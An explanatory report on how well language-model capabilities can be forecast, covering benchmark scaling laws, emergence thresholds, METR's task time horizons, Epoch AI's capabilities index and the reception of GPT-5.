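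The researchers tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely each family's results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right option was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high when the researchers instead used the right option's share of the probability assigned to all the answer options, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

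In the dispute over emergent abilities, some jumps in performance disappeared when it was measured with the Brier score. That score did not help with forecasting, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore smooth a curve without making it easier to forecast.

Averaging over a whole benchmark does not remove the problem either, because you can't tell from the average probability of the wrong options on which questions one of them is more probable than the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which might help. But at any given probability for the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether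 anyone could extrapolate them.

### Using other tests in place of compute

Most developers train only a few sizes of each model, too few to fit a reliable curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combines data from about 100 public models from many developers. Some developers get much better performance from the same compute than others, so the paper compares models on a scale built from benchmark scores instead of compute.

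They began with 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can summarise each model's scores with a few numbers. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

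Within each family, the first number rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and by 0.13 for the older OPT family. To forecast a new task, the researchers fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, and the weights w and the constant b depend on the task.

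They tried this on four BIG-bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities, fitting the curves to weaker models and testing them on stronger ones. For the first two tasks, the weaker models were those trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many models were already nearly perfect. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

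| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from the three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The forecasts from compute do badly partly because they mix model families, which a single developer would not have to do. The other forecasts are good for tasks that had been used as examples of unpredictability, although an error of 10 points is still large. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. That September they checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the predictions remained accurate.

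They then tried to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. They fitted the formula to weaker models, the best of which were around the level of GPT-3.5. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, the typical error for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 was about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by 6 points. Programming scores had the largest weight in both fitted formulas.

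The forecast is impressive, but nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed, because it predicts some of GPT-4's results from the model's scores on simpler tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. A developer planning a new model would first have to forecast those scores from compute.

The same method can predict when a new way of prompting will start to help. For GSM8K, the researchers used only the weaker models to fit one curve for ordinary prompting and another for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps. For a model as able as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²² FLOP, the curves predict scores of 2% with ordinary prompting and 3% with chain-of-thought. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they predict 18% and 64%. Here, two smooth curves accounted for the growing advantage of chain-of-thought prompting, which had seemed to start working suddenly at a certain model size.

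### Abilities that no small model has yet

All these methods work only if some models have begun to improve at the task. If every existing model scores at chance, a curve that rises next year and one that never rises fit the data equally well. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found has the same limitation.

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate the threshold from weaker models. They describe the score as

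score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, E is the threshold and A is how steeply the score rises beyond it. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the score began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models could already do the task. More fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further. They fitted

E = k × (ln D)^α + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and c are constants, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

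Suppose that α is 1, and that models fine-tuned on 3,000 examples begin to improve at a loss of 2.20, while those fine-tuned on 400 begin to improve at 2.10. The formula then gives a loss of 1.88 for five examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could predict that the ability will appear after a further drop of 0.12, and use a scaling law to estimate how much compute that would take.

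The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to copies of the smallest model saved during its training, then checked its predictions against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best of the small copies to see how far ahead the method could still predict.

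| Benchmark | Largest increase in compute with a successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9-fold |

These distances are short, and the standard for success was loose by comparison. Under OpenAI's 2020 compute law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times the compute, so an error of 0.1 could be as large as the whole distance on the last two benchmarks. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. On GSM8K, though, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

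They also estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model had only 70 billion parameters, and none of the models solved more than 0.16% of the problems.

### How often the curves fail

Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks used by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to show a clear one. The tasks came from standard benchmarks, so developers would encounter such cases in ordinary testing.

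The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores fitted a straight-line function of a transformed loss. Sudden rises counted as failures even if they followed an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. A method like that of Ruan and colleagues might predict some of these rises.

Some failures also come from the way researchers set up a study. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another group's data, which used a different number of answer options. This time on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's data showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a conclusion. When researchers measured loss on web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, the reading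 test that GPT-2 had taken, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

Errors can also enter at the first step. Small models are sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and a badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of one with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but the forecast was accurate only with 256.

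Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one that good 28% of the time for the smallest model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A developer who puts little effort into tuning the small models can easily get the slope wrong, and the error grows the further the forecast extends.

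Other recent papers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that the middle step of predicting loss is unnecessary, because a simple formula relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network, trained on the records of public models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. It uses individual losses because an average can hide progress on a few important tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves. But the network needs results from early in a model's training, so its task is easier than forecasting accuracy before training begins.

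*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) studies what score a developer can expect to reach, with high probability, after post-training a model with a given amount of pre-training compute. That score is closer to what a company needs to know, and it depends less on whether one model had an unusually good or bad training recipe.

### Written answers and longer prompts

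None of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study required a model to write out an answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested such tasks with Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and let each model try every problem many times. Their formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming results, with a floor added:

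−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α.

Here the pass rate is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and E₀, C₀ and α change with k.

They set aside the model trained with the most compute, 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, and tried to predict its results from models trained with less. On GSM8K, the forecasts were reliable only if at least one of those models had about a hundredth of that compute or more. Beyond that point, the error on the left side of the formula levelled off at around 10%, whether the model had one attempt per problem or a hundred. If the true pass rate were 10%, an error of that size would put the forecast between 8% and 12.6%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, reliable forecasts required a model with at least about a thirtieth of the compute.

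A second formula used the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution instead of the model's compute. On GSM8K, its constants stayed almost the same even when the researchers fitted it to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, though its forecasts were no more accurate overall than the first formula's. On MATH, its exponent was stable over only a hundredfold range of compute. To use this formula for a model that does not exist yet, a developer would also have to forecast that probability.

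Scores also depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains, which most forecasts ignore. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a term that grows with training compute by one that grows with prompt length. Both terms level off, and a penalty lowers the predicted score if the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Multiplying the terms reflects the idea that extra examples help only a model that can learn from them.

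The formula fitted 12 versions of Llama 2 well, with average errors of 1.0 points on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. But the versions came from only two original models, so the fit effectively covered two amounts of compute, one about twice the other. The researchers say the fit holds across three orders of magnitude of compute, but their five test models span only about two. The largest test model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, used 13 times as much compute as any model in the fit, and its errors were 2.4 points on arithmetic, 9.9 on common sense and 5.4 on translation. The worst error was on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which scored 26 points higher on common sense than the formula predicted.

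### Distance compared with a GPT generation

The table shows how far ahead, in compute, researchers have tested forecasts of scores or thresholds.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Orders of magnitude | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on programming problems | 1,000-fold | 3 | Unpublished |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, GSM8K | About 100-fold | 2 | About 10% of −log(pass rate) |
| Montgomery and colleagues, three kinds of task | 13-fold | 1.1 | 2 to 10 points |
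| Snell and colleagues, when an ability appears | 1.9- to 4.3-fold | 0.3 to 0.6 | Under 0.1 in the loss |

The method of Ruan and colleagues has no place in the table because it starts from a model's other scores.

GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. GPT-3 used between 80 and 1,200 times as much as GPT-2, or 1.9 to 3.1 orders more. OpenAI's forecast covered a gap of that size, and the GSM8K forecast barely did. But the GSM8K forecast was for a model with about a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute, and all of these tests were limited to one family of models or to ordinary next-token training. OpenAI changed its data and post-training between generations, as well as its compute.

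The gap matters most for abilities that the older model lacks. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues made predictions across a 4.3-fold gap in training compute. Even at that distance, a developer would have needed a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to predict an ability that first appeared at GPT-4's compute. That is about 16 times the compute used for GPT-3 and nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5.

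## The generations measured on one scale

We would need the same measurement of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to tell whether capability rose in equal steps. OpenAI did not report one on any of the five benchmarks below. Only LAMBADA, the last-word test, is older than GPT-2. HumanEval and GSM8K date from 2021, the year after GPT-3.

### Scores on five benchmarks

| Benchmark | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
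|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 63.2% (no examples) | 76.2% (no examples), 86.4% (with examples) | — | — |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | — | 79.3% (with examples) | 85.5% (10 examples) | 95.3% (10 examples) |
| MMLU | — | 43.9% (5 examples) | 70.0% (5 examples) | 86.4% (5 examples) |
| HumanEval | — | — | 48.1% (no examples) | 67.0% (no examples) |
| GSM8K | — | — | 57.1% (5 examples) | 92.0% (5 examples with working) |

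A dash means that OpenAI's papers on these models give no figure, though other researchers may have run the test.

Some figures within a row are not comparable either. GPT-2's 63.2% on LAMBADA depends on the filter for common words, which raised the score almost as much as the move to GPT-3 did. On GSM8K, OpenAI lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 had also been trained on part of the benchmark's training set. The table leaves out GPT-3's best-known GSM8K result, which comes from a fine-tuned version.

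### Points, errors and log-odds

The size of a step also depends on the unit. Besides counting percentage points, we can ask how many times smaller the error rate became, or use log-odds. If p is the share of right answers, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and 3 for 95%.

| Step and benchmark | Points gained | Error rate divided by | Log-odds gained |
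|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, LAMBADA without examples | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, HellaSwag | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, MMLU | 26.1 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, HellaSwag | 9.8 | 3.1 | 1.24 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, MMLU | 16.4 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, HumanEval | 18.9 | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, GSM8K | 34.9 | 5.4 | 2.16 |

On MMLU, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was much larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in percentage points, about equal in log-odds, and smaller in proportional reduction in errors. Correcting for guessing makes the first step larger in log-odds too. If we assume that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of success, GPT-3 knew 25% of the answers, GPT-3.5 60% and GPT-4 82%. The gains in log-odds are then 1.49 and 1.10.

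Percentage points understate gains near the top of a scale, as Epoch AI also notes. Log-odds come from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. If that described these models well, the ratio between the steps to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be roughly the same on every benchmark. But the step to GPT-4 was almost three times as large as the step to GPT-3.5 on HellaSwag and slightly smaller on MMLU. GPT-3.5 had improved much more on exam questions than on everyday scenes, a difference that a single ability score cannot represent.

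### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, expresses ability in terms of how long a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted the curve

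log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are constants for each model. When t equals h the log-odds are zero, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose that a model has a horizon of 5 minutes and that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. It would then succeed on about 80% of tasks that take a person one minute and 23% of those that take a person 20 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

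The horizons for the first three models below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data. Its GPT-2 figure agrees with the two seconds that Kwa and colleagues report. The GPT-4 figure and its interval come from METR (2026), which covers no earlier models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Compared with the previous model | Days since the previous model | Days per doubling |
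|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | | | |
| GPT-3 | 8.9 seconds | 3.7 times | 469 | 248 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 seconds | 4.1 times | 656 | 323 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 8.9 times | 364 | 115 |

By this measure, the steps to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were about equal, and the step to GPT-4 was more than twice as large. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) across all the models they tested up to early 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these four horizons alone gives a doubling time of 225 days. GPT-3.5's horizon is below that line by a factor of 1.8, and GPT-4's is above it by a factor of 1.6.

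The horizon did not rise evenly with compute. GPT-3 used at least 80 times as much compute as GPT-2, and its horizon was nearly four times as long. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and its horizon was 36 times as long.

### How good the early measurements are

Most of METR's tasks are far too hard for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so METR wrote 66 short ones that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, so it can succeed a quarter of the time by guessing. The next set starts at one minute, and most of its tasks take longer than four minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds therefore falls in a gap where METR had no tasks, and comes entirely from the fitted curve. Success rates also change abruptly between the two sets, so a smooth curve may be unreliable in the gap.

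METR could not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn them. It instead tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the replacements are more capable than the originals, these two points are too high.

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some of the old ones. On the new collection, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) instead of 5.4, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a different setup for using tools, so its trend since 2019 now combines old and new measurements. The doubling time is still 196 days, but GPT-4's horizon is now 5.8 times GPT-3.5's, down from 8.9 times.

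GPT-4's horizon may move so easily because it lies in a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Difficulty mostly rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a slightly better model can have a much longer horizon in this range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the result looked almost identical to METR's original graph. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than they measure task length.

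### A trend found afterwards

METR drew its graph in hindsight, which can easily make progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 look predictable. Nobody could have drawn it at the time, since METR published the method only in March 2025. The researchers already knew which models had turned out to be important and roughly how capable they were. They also compared several kinds of curve and chose the exponential because it fitted best.

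The researchers wrote the short tasks without looking at how any model performed on them. When they left those tasks out and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, growth was only about 20% faster than in the full trend. So there is little reason to suspect that they tailored the tasks to produce a straight line.

A good fit is still weak evidence, because almost any quantity that keeps rising by large factors looks fairly straight on a logarithmic axis. The line through the four GPT models accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their horizons, yet the horizon doubled nearly three times as fast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Extending the trend from GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have given a horizon of 56 seconds for GPT-3.5, but the actual figure was 36 seconds. Extending the trend from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would then have given 79 seconds for GPT-4, whose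 actual horizon was more than five minutes.

The line through the first four models, extended to GPT-5's release in August 2025, predicts a horizon of 51 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes on the old tasks, with an interval of 68 to 281, so the prediction would have been too low by a factor of 2.7. This is respectable for an extrapolation over more than two years, but it is still not a forecast, because the measure did not exist in 2023.

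METR's trend became a forecast once it was public. In early 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the best model in August would reach about 96 minutes. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes, well above the forecast, but the forecast was within the interval around GPT-5's measurement. One such success is better evidence of predictability than the trend's fit to all the earlier models, because METR could not adjust the trend to the result.

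### Epoch AI's index and the change of pace in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using item-response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, provided that other models link them. But the index has no external unit such as minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Its zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 19% better than GPT-4, which scores 125.8.

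The index is of little use for the steps before GPT-4. It can link models only through shared benchmarks, and GPT-2 shares few with its successors, as the table of scores above shows.

For later models, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, with the pace increasing by an estimated 90% in April 2024. METR's horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

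The two measures agree on the direction of the change but not on its size or date. The estimate for the slower period depends on few leading models. GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. METR's estimates also depend on the tasks used. From 2024 on, the horizon doubled every 109 days on the old collection of tasks and every 89 days on the new one.

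The change of pace counts against treating the earlier trend as proof of predictability. A forecaster who had extended the trend in either measure from the beginning of 2024 would have predicted too little progress. Scaling laws for next-token training would not have helped, because the likely cause was a different kind of training. By September 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR's latest entry, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 16 hours, the level above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

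### GPT-5 and its reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many people were disappointed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published the same day, described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to incremental gains. Wildeford's *GPT-5* reported that the model was about level with models from Google and xAI on a set of difficult science questions, and that it did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its progress on FrontierMath was only in line with the existing trend.

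GPT-5 was nevertheless far ahead of GPT-4 on both scales. It scored 24 points higher on the index, and the horizon on METR's new tasks rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because part of the increase lies in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. On the old tasks, the horizon grew about 25-fold, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Epoch AI considered both increases consistent with the long-term trend. The horizon also doubled at a similar rate in both periods, every 197 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 188 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

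Epoch AI also compared the two steps on separate benchmarks and found large gains at each step. This is weaker evidence because Epoch deliberately chose well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled, and these had the most room for improvement.

One explanation for the disappointment is that OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The measurements support this. On METR's new tasks, the horizon doubled 5.9 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and o3, released in April 2025, had already covered 5.1 of those doublings. GPT-5 was less than one doubling ahead of o3, while GPT-4 had been about three ahead of GPT-3.5. On the index, the reasoning model o1 had covered 16.5 of the 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by the end of 2024. Competitors' releases had also made GPT-5 less surprising. The lead on the index changed hands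 17 times after February 2024, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

If this explanation is complete, people who had not used the intermediate releases should have been impressed by GPT-5. GPT-4o had a horizon of only five or six minutes, so GPT-5 was an enormous improvement on this measure for someone used to GPT-4o. The subtitle of Wildeford's article calls GPT-5 "a giant leap for normal people", which is consistent with this explanation. But many ordinary users also complained, and the intermediate releases can't explain that.

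The launch is a more likely reason for their complaints. ChatGPT used a router, a program that sends each question either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed immediately. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning, and soon gave paying users their old models back. Some people may therefore have been judging a weaker model than the one METR tested, or missing one they preferred.

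The two scales may also overstate the progress that most people would notice. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's tasks cover exactly the skills that AI companies concentrate on, and that the horizons of recent models depend on very few tasks, with only 14 in one important range of task lengths. METR reports that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A large gain on self-contained software tasks may not make much difference to someone who wants help with a letter.

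The name GPT-5 raised expectations further, because people had learned from GPT-3 and GPT-4 to expect a leap from a new whole number. Yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Wildeford guessed that OpenAI had stopped trying for a big leap in intelligence. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* called the talk of AI hitting a wall an example of "expectations shaping reality". On this view, GPT-4 had seemed so impressive partly because GPT-3.5 had been useful as little more than a proof of concept.

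People could draw different conclusions from the same graph, depending on which curve they compared it with. Epoch AI considered GPT-5's horizon on trend. A LessWrong user called tdko compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which progress keeps accelerating. In that scenario, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and tdko took this as strong evidence against the scenario's faster curve.
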